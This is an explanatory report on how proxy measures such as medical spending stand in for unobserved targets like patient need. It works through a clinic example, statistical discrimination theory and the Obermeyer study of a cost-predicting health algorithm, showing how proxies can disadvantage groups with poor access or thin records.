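# Reliance on proxy measures when information is incomplete, and whom it favours

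## What a proxy is, and what it means for one to be stable

A proxy measure is a quantity people use in place of one they cannot observe, or as evidence about it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses two well-known examples. American school districts score teachers by changes in their students' test results, and COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, counts new arrests in place of new crimes. Most administration would be impossible without proxies, but they become contentious when information about what matters is poor. Decisions then rest on whatever is still well recorded, such as past spending, arrests, credit history or postcode, and this can change who gets a loan or a hospital bed.

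### A clinic with two phone calls to make

A hypothetical clinic phones patients in the week after they leave hospital to catch problems early. Today it has four patients to choose from and time for two calls.

| Patient | Access to care | True need (0–10) | Symptom score on file (0–10) | Spending last year (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | good | 8 | 7 | 16,000 |
| B | good | 6 | 7 | 12,000 |
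| C | poor | 8 | 3 | 10,000 |
| D | poor | 3 | 4 | 3,750 |

The clinic should phone A and C, but its staff can't see the need column. The symptom score comes from what doctors and nurses wrote down, and they wrote very little about C because C missed two appointments. Spending is on file for everyone, to the dollar. The clinic phones A and B whether it goes by symptoms or by spending.

True need is the *target*, the quantity the decision should depend on. Spending is a *proxy* for it. The symptom score is also a proxy in the broad sense of the word. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, notes that all measurement involves proxies in this sense, since what people measure is never quite identical to what they want to know. In the narrower sense, a proxy is a different kind of quantity from the target, such as the cost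 of care used in place of the severity of an illness. The clinic has one measure that is close to need but has many missing values, and another that is complete but less closely related to need. Much of the argument about proxies is over what to do with two such measures.

Spending can enter the clinic's model in two places. As an *input proxy*, it is one of the facts the model uses about each patient, with last year's bills serving as evidence of current need. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an odder example, a stroke-risk model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all statistically significant predictors. These are signs that a person uses a lot of health care, but none is relevant to predicting strokes.

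Spending is an *outcome proxy* when the model learns to predict it. To train a model, the clinic needs past patients whose outcomes it knows (machine-learning researchers call these recorded outcomes *labels*). Patient files don't record medical need directly, so the model is trained to predict next year's spending instead. Obermeyer and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that this substitution led a widely used American algorithm to score Black patients lower than equally sick white patients. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the medical need that nobody observes and Y for the cost that the model predicts. Strong performance on Y does not establish that the predictions are valid for Y*.

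The same goes for *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30 percent chance of a costly year and thirty of them have one, it is well calibrated for cost, but nobody has checked whether it is calibrated for need.

*Reliance* is how much a decision changes when only the proxy changes. To test a model's reliance on spending, we can raise C's spending to 13,000 dollars, leave everything else the same, and see whether C now gets a call. Whether the model should rely on spending is a separate question. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) measures reliance in language models in much the same way. One of its tasks is choosing which of two discharged patients to call first.

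### Noise, bias and stability

Jacobs and Wallach use height to show two different ways for a measurement to be off. Measure someone with a ruler many times and the readings scatter, because the angle was wrong or the marks are coarse, but their average closes in on the true height. That scatter is *noise*. Now collect heights from dating websites instead. Men and women both overstate their height there, men more often and by more, and no amount of averaging gets rid of it. That is *bias* in the statistician's sense of systematic error, with no implication of prejudice. In this case it also differs between groups. In symbols of the simplest kind:

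recorded value = target + bias + noise

*Reliability* is the share of a measure's variance that comes from the target and not from noise:

reliability = variance of target / (variance of target + variance of noise)

Suppose need has a variance of 4 across patients and the symptom score adds noise with a variance of 1. Reliability is then 4/5, or 0.8. For patients with thin records, the noise might have a variance of 4, which lowers reliability to 0.5. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) gives this ratio as the factor by which noise in a single input flattens a regression line. Reliability does not measure bias. If every patient with poor access scored three points lower, the variance within that group would not change, and neither would the reliability.

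A *stable proxy* is one whose measurement error, which here has to mean noise, does not grow when the other information about the target gets worse. The billing office records C's 10,000 dollars as precisely as A's 16,000, although C's symptom record is nearly empty and A's is nearly complete. Stability is a comparison between patients, and a stable proxy can still be almost useless. For example, a postcode is about as stable as a proxy can be, but it may carry hardly any information about who needs a phone call.

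A stable proxy isn't necessarily valid. In the table, patients with good access spend 2,000 dollars per point of need and patients with poor access spend 1,250, because patients who can't get appointments aren't billed for them. Spending follows need perfectly within each group, but across the two groups it ranks B above C, who is sicker. Jacobs and Wallach draw this distinction with two questions from earlier social science: "can it be repeated?" for reliability, and "is it right?" for validity. They point out that the cost of care reflects access to care as well as health. Noise is fairly easy to catch because repeated readings disagree, but checking a stable, biased measure against itself won't reveal the bias.

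Even the assumption that spending is a stable proxy is somewhat idealised. Bills record spending exactly, but a patient who sees a doctor once a year probably has more irregular spending than one who goes every month, and a single ambulance ride can account for most of the total. Spending could therefore vary more around need for the patients whose symptom records are thin. The size of the difference would have to be estimated from the data in each case.

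### Three kinds of incomplete information

"Incomplete information" can mean several things in the clinic, and they call for different remedies. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) sort the uncertainty in decision systems into six types, from the choice of goal to the feedback after deployment, but three situations are enough for the clinic.

**A missing or noisy input about the person.** C's symptom score is an obvious example, and real records have the same defect. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, compared what about 134,000 Americans reported about their health with their electronic files. People who had delayed care or struggled to afford it had an average of 2.0 self-reported conditions missing from their files, against 1.7 for everyone else. Part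 of that gap may arise because these patients report more illness. Rates for a single condition avoid this problem. Among people who reported hypertension, it was missing from the files of 47 percent of those with poor access to care and 41 percent of those with good access, so the difference was modest and both groups had a lot of missing data.

It matters a good deal whether anyone can tell that the data are missing. A blank field at least warns the clinic. Akpinar and colleagues study the nastier case, in which the field shows a zero. American government agencies routinely hold medical claims for people on public insurance but not for the privately insured, so a privately insured person with ten visits to a psychiatrist can look just like someone who has never been to one. (Here it is the users of public services who have the fuller records. Thin files do not always belong to the poor.)

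**There may be too few past outcomes to learn from.** The clinic could have perfect files on today's four patients and still be unsure how C will do, if only a handful of its past patients resembled C. In principle, more cases would reduce this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues note that it tends to be larger for groups an institution has historically turned away, such as applicants banks rarely lent to, because the institution has less data on them.

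**Outcomes that arrive late, or only for some people.** One of the main reasons to use an outcome proxy is that the outcome arrives late. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta on checking proxies, lists outcomes that take months to mature, need slow human review, or can be observed for only a small part of the population. Waiting is enough for outcomes that take months, but it doesn't help when an earlier decision determined whose outcomes could be observed. If the clinic assesses need properly only during the phone call, patients it doesn't phone are never assessed, and a model trained on the assessments learns from the people selected under the old rule. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for evaluating a new system come from the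 decision system that people want to improve. Similarly, a bank cannot find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

These situations overlap. If nobody tested a patient, the inputs lack that test result, and the database may also list the patient as not having the disease. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, warn that such a negative label may reflect only the absence of a test. In that case, the clinic would be training its model to treat an untested patient as one without the disease.

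### Proxies for need and proxies for group

Lawyers and fairness researchers often use "proxy" differently, to mean an input that tracks a *protected attribute* the model never sees. Wu and Xiao follow this usage. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which law or policy restricts decisions. To keep the two meanings separate, this report uses *group-linked field* for an input whose values differ between groups defined by a protected attribute.

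Insurance type shows why the two meanings are easily confused. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) treats insurance type as a possible proxy for socioeconomic status, and arrival by ambulance as one for access to care, and cautions that such variables can introduce bias if they correlate with race or gender. Either variable could also carry information about how ill someone is. Two comparisons can distinguish these roles. If, among patients of the same race, those with one kind of insurance turn out to need more care than those with another, insurance type is evidence about the target. If the mix of insurance types differs between races, it is group-linked. Neither result determines the other, and many fields are both evidence about the target and group-linked.

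Spending is such a field. It rises with illness, but where access to care is unequal, it is also lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients. Deleting it from the clinic's files would remove a field linked to race, but also some real evidence about need, and no statistical procedure can determine by itself whether that is a good trade.

### Fixed mismatch and proxy drift

In the table, spending understated the need of patients with poor access from the day the clinic first looked at it, which makes this a *fixed mismatch*. The clinic could correct for it by properly assessing a sample of patients once and working out the rate for each group. Dividing C's 10,000 dollars by 1,250 instead of 2,000 gives the right answer of 8.

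Now suppose the hospital starts a free shuttle bus. Patients with poor access keep more of their appointments, and their spending rises to 1,600 dollars per point of need. C is no sicker than before but now spends 12,800 dollars. The old correction, which repaired a fixed mismatch, now introduces error by putting C's need at 10.2 on a scale that ends at 10. This is *proxy drift*, a change in the relation between proxy and target over time, between places or when the proxy is put to a new use. Darmon and colleagues make the same distinction between error in the proxy itself and a shift that makes the historical relation between proxy and outcome fail in the setting where people want to apply it.

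Drift can happen without any visible change in the data. Adebamowo and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis code that stays the same while the condition it refers to shifts between hospitals or eras. They use a different term, *descriptor sedimentation*, for a label that becomes fixed in one population and that later users treat as if it fitted any other. The label itself has not drifted in that case, but if its relation to the target differs in the new population, then in practice it no longer stands for the same thing, as happened with the clinic's shuttle bus.

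People can accept all of these definitions and still disagree about what the clinic should do. Some think relying on spending is sound inference when the symptom record is sparse. Others think the mistake is choosing spending as the outcome to predict. Some think models give too much weight to whatever is easy to read, and others think law or policy should bar some proxies even when they predict well. They disagree about who gains and who loses when an institution measures one group less precisely than another, about when a proxy stops tracking its target, and about whether anyone can detect drift while the true outcome is missing.

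## The view that relying on proxies is sound inference

Economists worked out the case for relying on proxies half a century ago, while trying to explain why American employers paid Black workers and women less. *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (Phelps, 1972) starts with a traveller in a strange town who has to choose between eating dinner at the hotel and going out. Checking the restaurants first would take too long. If the traveller believes the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time, always eating out is a sensible rule, even though the hotel would sometimes have been better.

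Phelps argues that an employer who cares only about profit is in a similar position. Finding out about each applicant costs money, so the employer uses skin color or sex as a "proxy for relevant data not sampled". The employer's beliefs about each group might come from earlier hires, or from a general view that Black people and women grow up at a disadvantage. Phelps's theory doesn't require the employer to dislike anybody, unlike Gary Becker's earlier theory, which traced discrimination to a distaste for certain workers. By the same reasoning, a clinic that relies on spending when its symptom records are sparse is making the best use of the information it has.

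### From a test score to a prediction

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, give a simple version of the mathematics. An employer wants to know an applicant's skill, q, but sees only a test score, y:

y = q + u

Here u is noise that averages zero and is unrelated to skill. Suppose the average skill in the applicant's group is m. The employer needs the best prediction of q for an applicant who scored y.

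The straight line that predicts skill from scores with the least squared error has a slope of Cov(q, y) / Var(y), where the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities move together. Since the noise is unrelated to skill, Cov(q, y) is just Var(q), and Var(y) is Var(q) + Var(u). The slope is therefore

g = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

which is the reliability of the test. The line also has to pass through the group average, because people with an average score have average skill. That gives

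predicted q = m + g(y − m) = (1 − g)m + gy

If skill and noise both follow a normal distribution, no other formula, straight or curved, does better on average.

Suppose an applicant scores 70 and belongs to a group whose skill has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100. With a noise variance of 25, g is 100/125, or 0.8, and the predicted skill is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66. With a noise variance of 300, g drops to 0.25 and the prediction to 55. The employer predicts a skill below 70 because a score of 70 could come from someone with a skill of 60 and ten points of good luck, or someone with a skill of 80 and ten points of bad luck. The two kinds of luck are equally likely, but in this group people with a skill of 60 are about 55 times as common as people with a skill of 80.

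Group membership affects the prediction through m, the group mean. Suppose a second applicant also scores 70 but comes from a group with a mean of 40. The predictions for the two applicants are 66 and 64 with the good test, and 55 and 47.5 with the bad one. The gap between them grows from 2 points to 7.5, although their groups and scores are the same as before. *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026) applies the same rule to college graduates in India, where employers base pay more on their beliefs about a graduate's group when they can learn little about the individual. The rule can also serve as a benchmark for other decision makers, including language models, which Wu and Xiao found to depart from it.

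### Several signals at once

Most decisions use more than one piece of evidence. The best estimate is a weighted average of the prior belief and each new signal, where each item's weight is its *precision* (1 divided by its variance) as a share of the total precision. Phelps describes the weights on skin color and test scores in much the same way, as inversely related to the variances.

In the clinic example, need runs from 0 to 100, with a mean of 50 and a variance of 100 across patients. The clinic has converted the symptom score and last year's spending to the same scale. Spending has a noise variance of 100 for all patients. The symptom score has a noise variance of 25 for patients with full files and 400 for patients with thin ones. For a full file, the precisions are 0.01 for the average, 0.04 for symptoms and 0.01 for spending, so spending gets 0.01/0.06, or 0.17, of the weight. For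 a thin file, the precision of the symptom score falls to 0.0025 and the total to 0.0225, so the weight on spending rises to 0.44.

The table follows a patient whose need is 70 and whose symptom score happens to be exactly right.

| | Full file | Thin file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on the average patient | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Weight on the symptom score | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Weight on spending | 0.17 | 0.44 |
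| Estimate if spending reads 70 | 66.7 | 61.1 |
| Estimate if spending reads 60 | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| Loss from the low reading | 1.7 | 4.4 |

Spending is equally informative in both columns. Its weight more than doubles in the second only because the symptom score is less informative there. A clinic that kept using the weights for full files would make larger errors on average, which is the core of the argument that relying on proxies is sound inference.

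The last two rows show what happens if poor access to care makes spending read 10 points low for one group and nobody corrects it. That group's loss is 10 times the weight on spending, so it grows from 1.7 points to 4.4 as the symptom records deteriorate, even though the bias stays the same size. The loss cannot exceed 5 points, because even with a worthless symptom score, half the weight would remain on the average patient.

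This patient's estimate also falls when their file contains little information, because the clinic then gives more weight to the average. Even if spending reads 70, the estimate drops from 66.7 to 61.1. But the estimate for a patient with a need of 30 rises by the same amount, so these errors cancel across the group. The error from biased spending doesn't cancel, because it lowers the estimate for every member of the group, whatever their need.

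Aigner and Cain dismissed this kind of bias in a footnote as inconsequential. They point out that if one group's scores are too low by a constant amount, the employer can add that amount back, and the reliability of the test is unaffected. This is correct, but the employer has to know the size of the error and which applicants belong to the group. Without that knowledge, the weights in the table account for the noise but not the bias.

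The formula also requires the errors in the signals to be independent. If they are, five readings, each with a noise variance of 100, are as informative as one reading with a variance of 20. But a patient who misses appointments has both fewer recorded symptoms and lower bills. Because these two low readings share a cause, they are weaker evidence of low need than two with separate causes, and a clinic that treated them as independent would be too confident.

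### Noise in one input moves weight to another

If the clinic knows the true need of some past patients, it can estimate the same weights with an ordinary regression of need on symptoms and spending, without working out these precisions by hand, at least when all the files are equally good. Regression can also give weight to an input that is connected with the outcome only through another input.

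Suppose an outcome depends only on how severe an illness is. The data also include a score for the patient's postcode, which has a correlation of 0.6 with severity but no effect of its own. Both have a variance of 100. If the clinic measures severity exactly, regression gives severity a weight of 1 and the postcode a weight of 0. If the severity measure has added noise with a variance of 100, its weight falls to 0.39 and the postcode's rises to 0.37, because the postcode carries information about the part of severity that the noisy measure no longer captures. The new weights give the best available predictions, but they don't mean that postcodes affect the outcome.

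A single regression also applies the same weights to everybody. Suppose half of the clinic's patients have full files and half have thin ones, and the model has no input showing which is which. In the example with symptoms and spending, it puts a weight of about 0.40 on spending for all of them, which is close to right for the thin files but far too high for the full ones, where the right weight was 0.17. Patients from the group with biased spending lose about 4 points relative to other patients even if their own files are full, because other people's files are thin. A model that had data on how complete each file was, and adjusted its weights accordingly, would avoid this.

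Fitting the model to true need doesn't fully remove the bias either. The model adjusts its baseline so that its predictions are right on average across all patients. If the two groups are the same size and equally sick, it underestimates need in the group with low spending and overestimates it in the other by the same amount.

### Whether employers behave this way

Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, looked for this kind of inference in American wages. Employers can easily see an applicant's years of schooling, but they usually can't see their score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which the researchers had from a long-running national survey of young people. If employers use schooling as a proxy for ability, new workers' pay should follow schooling closely. After some years, when managers have seen their work, pay should depend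 less on schooling and more on whatever the AFQT measures.

Even if employers are learning about workers' ability, the effect of schooling on pay, taken alone, should stay flat over a career, because workers' later performance matches, on average, what employers expected from their schooling. The effect should fall only when the wage equation also allows the effect of the AFQT to grow with experience, because the AFQT then captures ability for which schooling had been a proxy.

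Altonji and Pierret used 21,058 wage observations from 2,976 Black and white men, up to 1992. Their equations controlled for race, urban residence, first occupation and economy-wide changes in the pay for schooling and test scores. The effects below are in log points, which are close to percentages.

| Effect on wages | New worker | After ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more year of schooling | 8.3 | 6.0 |
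| AFQT score one standard deviation higher | −0.6 | 6.9 |

Both changes are in the predicted direction. The rise for the AFQT, 7.5 points with a standard error of 2.9, is fairly secure. The fall for schooling, 2.3 points with a standard error of 1.2, is barely distinguishable from zero. When the equation left out the growing effect of the AFQT, the effect of schooling fell by only 0.3 points in ten years, which also fits the prediction.

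The researchers also tested two other facts that employers would find hard to see. A sibling's wage had no clear association with a new worker's pay, but after ten years, workers whose sibling's wage was 10 percent higher earned about 1.5 percent more. The association between father's education and pay also grew over time, but not by a statistically significant amount.

On-the-job training is the main rival explanation. If abler workers get more training, the effect of the AFQT would grow even if employers had known everything from the start. In a version of the equation with all three hidden facts, adding measures of training cut the growth in the AFQT effect from 8.4 points to 4.6, with a standard error of 2.9. Altonji and Pierret reply that better-educated workers usually get more training too, so training alone should have made schooling more valuable over time, but schooling became less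 valuable. They conclude that training and employer learning both play a part, and that they can't tell from their data how much each contributes.

The results for race were different. If employers used race as they seem to use schooling, there would be a pay gap between new Black and white workers, and it would narrow with experience once the equation allowed the effect of the AFQT to grow. Among men with the same schooling and AFQT scores, the estimated gap was almost zero at the start and widened by about 13 points over ten years. Allowing for the growing effect of the AFQT reduced the widening to 8 points but didn't reverse it. Altonji and Pierret saw little evidence in this that employers used race to set wages, perhaps because doing so is illegal.

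That reading deserves some caution. The estimate of the starting gap has a standard error of 6 points, so a gap of 12 points in either direction would be hard to rule out. The data also cover only men who had jobs, so they might not show whether employers used race to decide whom to hire. Altonji and Pierret add that the later widening could itself come from discrimination, for example in access to mentors and training. Their study gives reasonable support to the idea that employers treat schooling as a proxy and rely on it less as better information arrives, but much less support to Phelps's original example.

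### How much of the pay gap the theory explains

Aigner and Cain doubted that the theory explained much labour-market discrimination. They define discrimination between groups as unequal average pay for equal average productivity. If two groups have the same average skill and employers predict correctly, average pay is the same in both, however unreliable the test is for one of them. With the numbers used earlier, an applicant who scores 70 gets 66 under the good test and 55 under the bad one, but an applicant who scores 30 gets 34 and 45. The bad test therefore lowers pay for the strongest members of the badly measured group and raises it for the weakest, leaving the group's average unchanged.

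Aigner and Cain needed a further assumption to produce a gap in average pay, and one candidate was that employers are cautious. After the test, the remaining variance in an applicant's skill is Var(q) × (1 − g), which is 20 for the good test and 75 for the bad one. An employer who dislikes uncertainty would therefore take a larger discount off every wage in the group with the bad test, lowering that group's average pay. But large firms can absorb a few bad hires, and less cautious employers would bid up the wages of underpaid workers. A large discount would also create a market for better tests. Aigner and Cain were trying to explain pay differences of perhaps 10 to 30 percent for the same years of schooling, which they thought too large for caution alone. The theory also predicts that low-scoring Black workers would earn more than low-scoring white ones if tests were less reliable for Black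 workers and the discount for caution were small, but they knew of no data showing this.

They saw more promise in cases where employers hire only people above a cutoff, an idea that *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Borjas and Goldberg, 1978) developed. Defenders of the inference view reply more generally that the formula gives the correct conclusion from the evidence, however much of the pay gap it accounts for. Phelps wrote that he did not know whether most discrimination was of this kind. The reply is fair, but it concedes a lot, because the possibility that an employer reached a decision by sound inference is not evidence that the employer did.

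Two people with a true skill of 70, one from a group with a mean of 50 and one from a group with a mean of 40, will on average get predictions of 55 and 47.5 under the bad test. Aigner and Cain call this inequality "profoundly disturbing", and take some comfort that it should shrink as employers learn more. But they reject the obvious remedy of equal pay for equal scores, because in their terms it would discriminate against the group with the higher average, whose members are more productive at any given score. They accept that the law may define discrimination differently, and that paying people their expected productivity is not necessarily good social policy. Phelps writes more bluntly, "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical." So even the theory's founders did not think that sound inference settled whether an employer should be allowed to act on it.

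### When the beliefs are wrong

All the arithmetic so far assumes that employers know the true group averages and the true amounts of noise. Aigner and Cain defend this assumption by arguing that an employer who wrongly believes that white workers are more productive will overpay them and lose business to competitors who know better. They concede that the argument fails if every employer makes the same mistake.

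Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, give reasons why mistaken beliefs about groups might persist. People exaggerate the traits that distinguish one group from another. Employers who rarely hire from a group get little feedback about it, and learning more would mean hiring people they expect to be worse. Of 105 empirical papers on discrimination in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018, 49 tested whether it came from dislike or from beliefs, but only 7 tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

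Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 589 people, recruited online in the United States and India, answered 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each saw 20 profiles listing facts such as age, gender, country and favourite film, and named the highest wage they would pay each worker. An employer who made a hire earned one cent for each correct answer the worker had given, minus the wage. The researchers then asked the employers how well they thought each group had done.

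| | Wage offered (cents) | Believed score | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers in the US | 30.7 | 32.1 | 37.0 |
| Workers in India | 32.9 | 34.8 | 36.4 |
| Men | 31.9 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| Women | 30.9 | 32.1 | 35.0 |

The employers offered Indian workers about 2 cents more because they thought Indians had scored nearly 3 points higher. In fact, the Americans had scored slightly higher. A researcher who assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate would have concluded that they disliked Americans. The employers also underestimated the gap between men and women. They thought men had scored less than 2 points higher, but the difference was more than 3.

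Bohren and colleagues then told the employers the true averages and had them make ten more offers. The extra pay for Indian workers fell by half. The gap between men and women grew by more than half, although that change was only marginally significant. This result partly supports the view that employers are making inferences, since they moved their offers towards the evidence. It also shows that employers can make inferences and still base their decisions on wrong beliefs. The experiment establishes that such beliefs can produce discrimination, but it provides little evidence of how common they are among real employers, because the setting was artificial, the sums were small and the employers had no chance to learn from earlier hires.

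Wrong beliefs do the most damage when other information is poor. In the formula for a single test, an error in the group average shifts the prediction by (1 − g) times that error. If an employer underestimates a group's average by 10 points, the prediction is 2 points too low with the good test and 7.5 points too low with the bad one. Mistakes about the noise also matter. An employer who believes that the good test is as noisy as the bad one will predict 55 for an applicant who scored 70, when the right prediction is 66.

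*Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) shows that better information doesn't always narrow the gaps between groups. Information about individuals makes employers' beliefs about the group matter less, which tends to raise the pay of groups that employers underrate and lower the pay of groups they overrate. It can also help firms give people more suitable work, which never lowers average pay. But if employers underrate two groups to different degrees, the same new information may help one more than the other.

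Suppose that half of the workers in each of two groups produce 1 unit and the rest produce nothing. Employers believe that the productive share is 20 percent in the first group and 5 percent in the second, and they pay each worker what they expect the worker to produce. With no information about individuals, average pay is 0.20 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, a gap of 0.15. If everyone then takes a test that correctly identifies a worker's type 80 percent of the time, a pass raises an employer's estimate to 0.50 for a worker in the first group, but only to 0.17 for a worker in the second. Average pay rises to about 0.28 and 0.09, and the gap widens to 0.19. Employers who update their beliefs correctly still pay the groups unequally because their starting beliefs are wrong. A perfect test would close the gap.

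## The view that the error lies in the outcome chosen for prediction

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues named the "Oracle Test", which is to imagine an oracle that predicts the proxy without error and ask what concerns remain. For the clinic, the oracle would be a model that predicts next year's spending perfectly. If the four patients spend the same amounts as last year, the model still ranks B above C, who is sicker.

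For the clinic, the main concern remains. The weights in the previous section were the right ones for predicting need, and a regression could find them only because the clinic knew the true need of some past patients. A regression trained on spending finds the right weights for predicting spending. If both quantities are on the same scale, then for any patient's file

best prediction of spending = best prediction of need + expected gap between spending and need

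At 2,000 dollars per point of need, C's spending corresponds to a need of 5, so the gap for C is −3. If the gap were the same for everybody, it would shift all the predictions equally and the clinic would still phone the right people. But if anything in the file correlates with the gap, such as a run of missed appointments, a good model predicts the gap along with the need. Better algorithms and more data only make it predict both more accurately. People who hold this view therefore place the error in the choice of what the model should predict, which is made before the modelling starts.

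### Why designers choose a stand-in

Designers often know that spending is not the same as need, but they use it because they have so much spending data. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) gives two other examples of plentiful data standing in for scarce data. Travel sites such as Expedia have few purchases of any one product but many clicks, so they recommend what people are likely to click on. A small hospital sees too few cases of a disease to build its own risk score, so it borrows one from a larger hospital with different patients.

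Bastani explains the choice between true and proxy outcomes as a trade-off between bias and variance. A model trained on a few true outcomes is right on average, but its predictions vary heavily with which cases are in the data. Training on many proxy outcomes greatly reduces this variance but introduces bias, a systematic error. Expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias.

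The simplest case is estimating a single average, such as the average need of patients who live alone. Suppose individual outcomes have a variance of 400, whether the clinic measures true need or a proxy on the same scale. The average of n outcomes then has an error variance of 400/n.

| | 100 true outcomes | 10,000 proxy outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance | 4 | 0.04 |
| Squared bias | 0 | b² |
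| Expected squared error | 4 | 0.04 + b² |

The proxy gives the smaller error until its bias, b, nears 2. With only 25 true outcomes, the error variance of an estimate based on them would be 16, and the proxy would give the smaller error until its bias neared 4. So the less a designer knows about the true outcome, the more bias it makes sense to accept in the proxy.

That reasoning looks weaker when the bias differs between groups. Suppose the clinic has ten types of patient, with 100 true outcomes and 10,000 bills for each type. Spending is unbiased for nine types and biased 5 points low for the tenth. The average squared error across types is 2.54 for spending and 4 for the true outcomes, so a designer who compares the averages will choose spending. For the tenth type, though, the squared error is 25.04 with spending and 4 with the true outcomes. Choosing spending is competent by the usual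 standard, but it puts nearly all of the error on one group.

Bastani proves similar results for regressions with many inputs. Training on true outcomes alone gives an error in the weights that grows with the number of inputs and shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. Training on the proxy gives an error of at least half the total difference between the proxy's weights and the true ones, however many proxy outcomes there are. Data scientists often average the two models, or train one model on both kinds of data and count the true outcomes more heavily. Neither method can beat the better of the two separate models by more than a constant factor.

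In Bastani's alternative, the designer fits a model to the proxy outcomes, then uses the few true outcomes to correct it, with a penalty on each correction so that most weights stay the same. This works well if the bias is tied to only a few inputs. In Expedia's data it was tied almost entirely to price, because people click on expensive hotels that they won't book. The method may work less well when the bias comes from poor access to health care, which probably lowers the use of appointments, scans and prescriptions all at once, so a few corrections wouldn't be enough.

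### An algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

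Obermeyer and colleagues had data that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict and the patients' later health. The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

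| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the following year, in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores were well calibrated to costs for both Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked only costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But the scores were badly calibrated to illness. Both the number of conditions and laboratory results showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

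Both findings can be true because Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients. The gap was 1,801 dollars a year among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and 1,144 dollars among those with the same specific illnesses. Black patients' bills were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the data had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including barriers such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

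The study's most quoted result, that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients chosen automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. They used each patient's actual number of illnesses in the year being predicted, which would not be available when a prediction is made, and they never brought in a sick white patient from below the cutoff. The result is a good illustration of how large the gap in health was, but a poor forecast of whom a better algorithm would choose.

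Doctors had the final say on enrolment and could have corrected the scores, but did so only slightly. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

### What happened when the label changed

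To test this view directly, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the outcome. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest in data it had not seen.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
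| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own outcome, but the differences are small enough that someone choosing on accuracy could reasonably have picked any of the three. Yet the share of Black patients almost doubles from the first row to the last. The 26.7 percent figure is a more realistic guide than 46.5 percent to what changing the label can achieve, because it comes from a model that a hospital could run.

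The algorithm's maker then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the maker and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence for the view, because they did not change the inputs or the training process, adjust the weights by hand, or adjust for race.

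The original label can reasonably be defended, however, because the programmes exist partly to save money, and an insurer that wants to find expensive patients has no reason to predict anything else. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that the programmes don't reduce costs overall. They work by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. If that's right, total cost was a questionable target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget, and avoidable cost would have been a better one.

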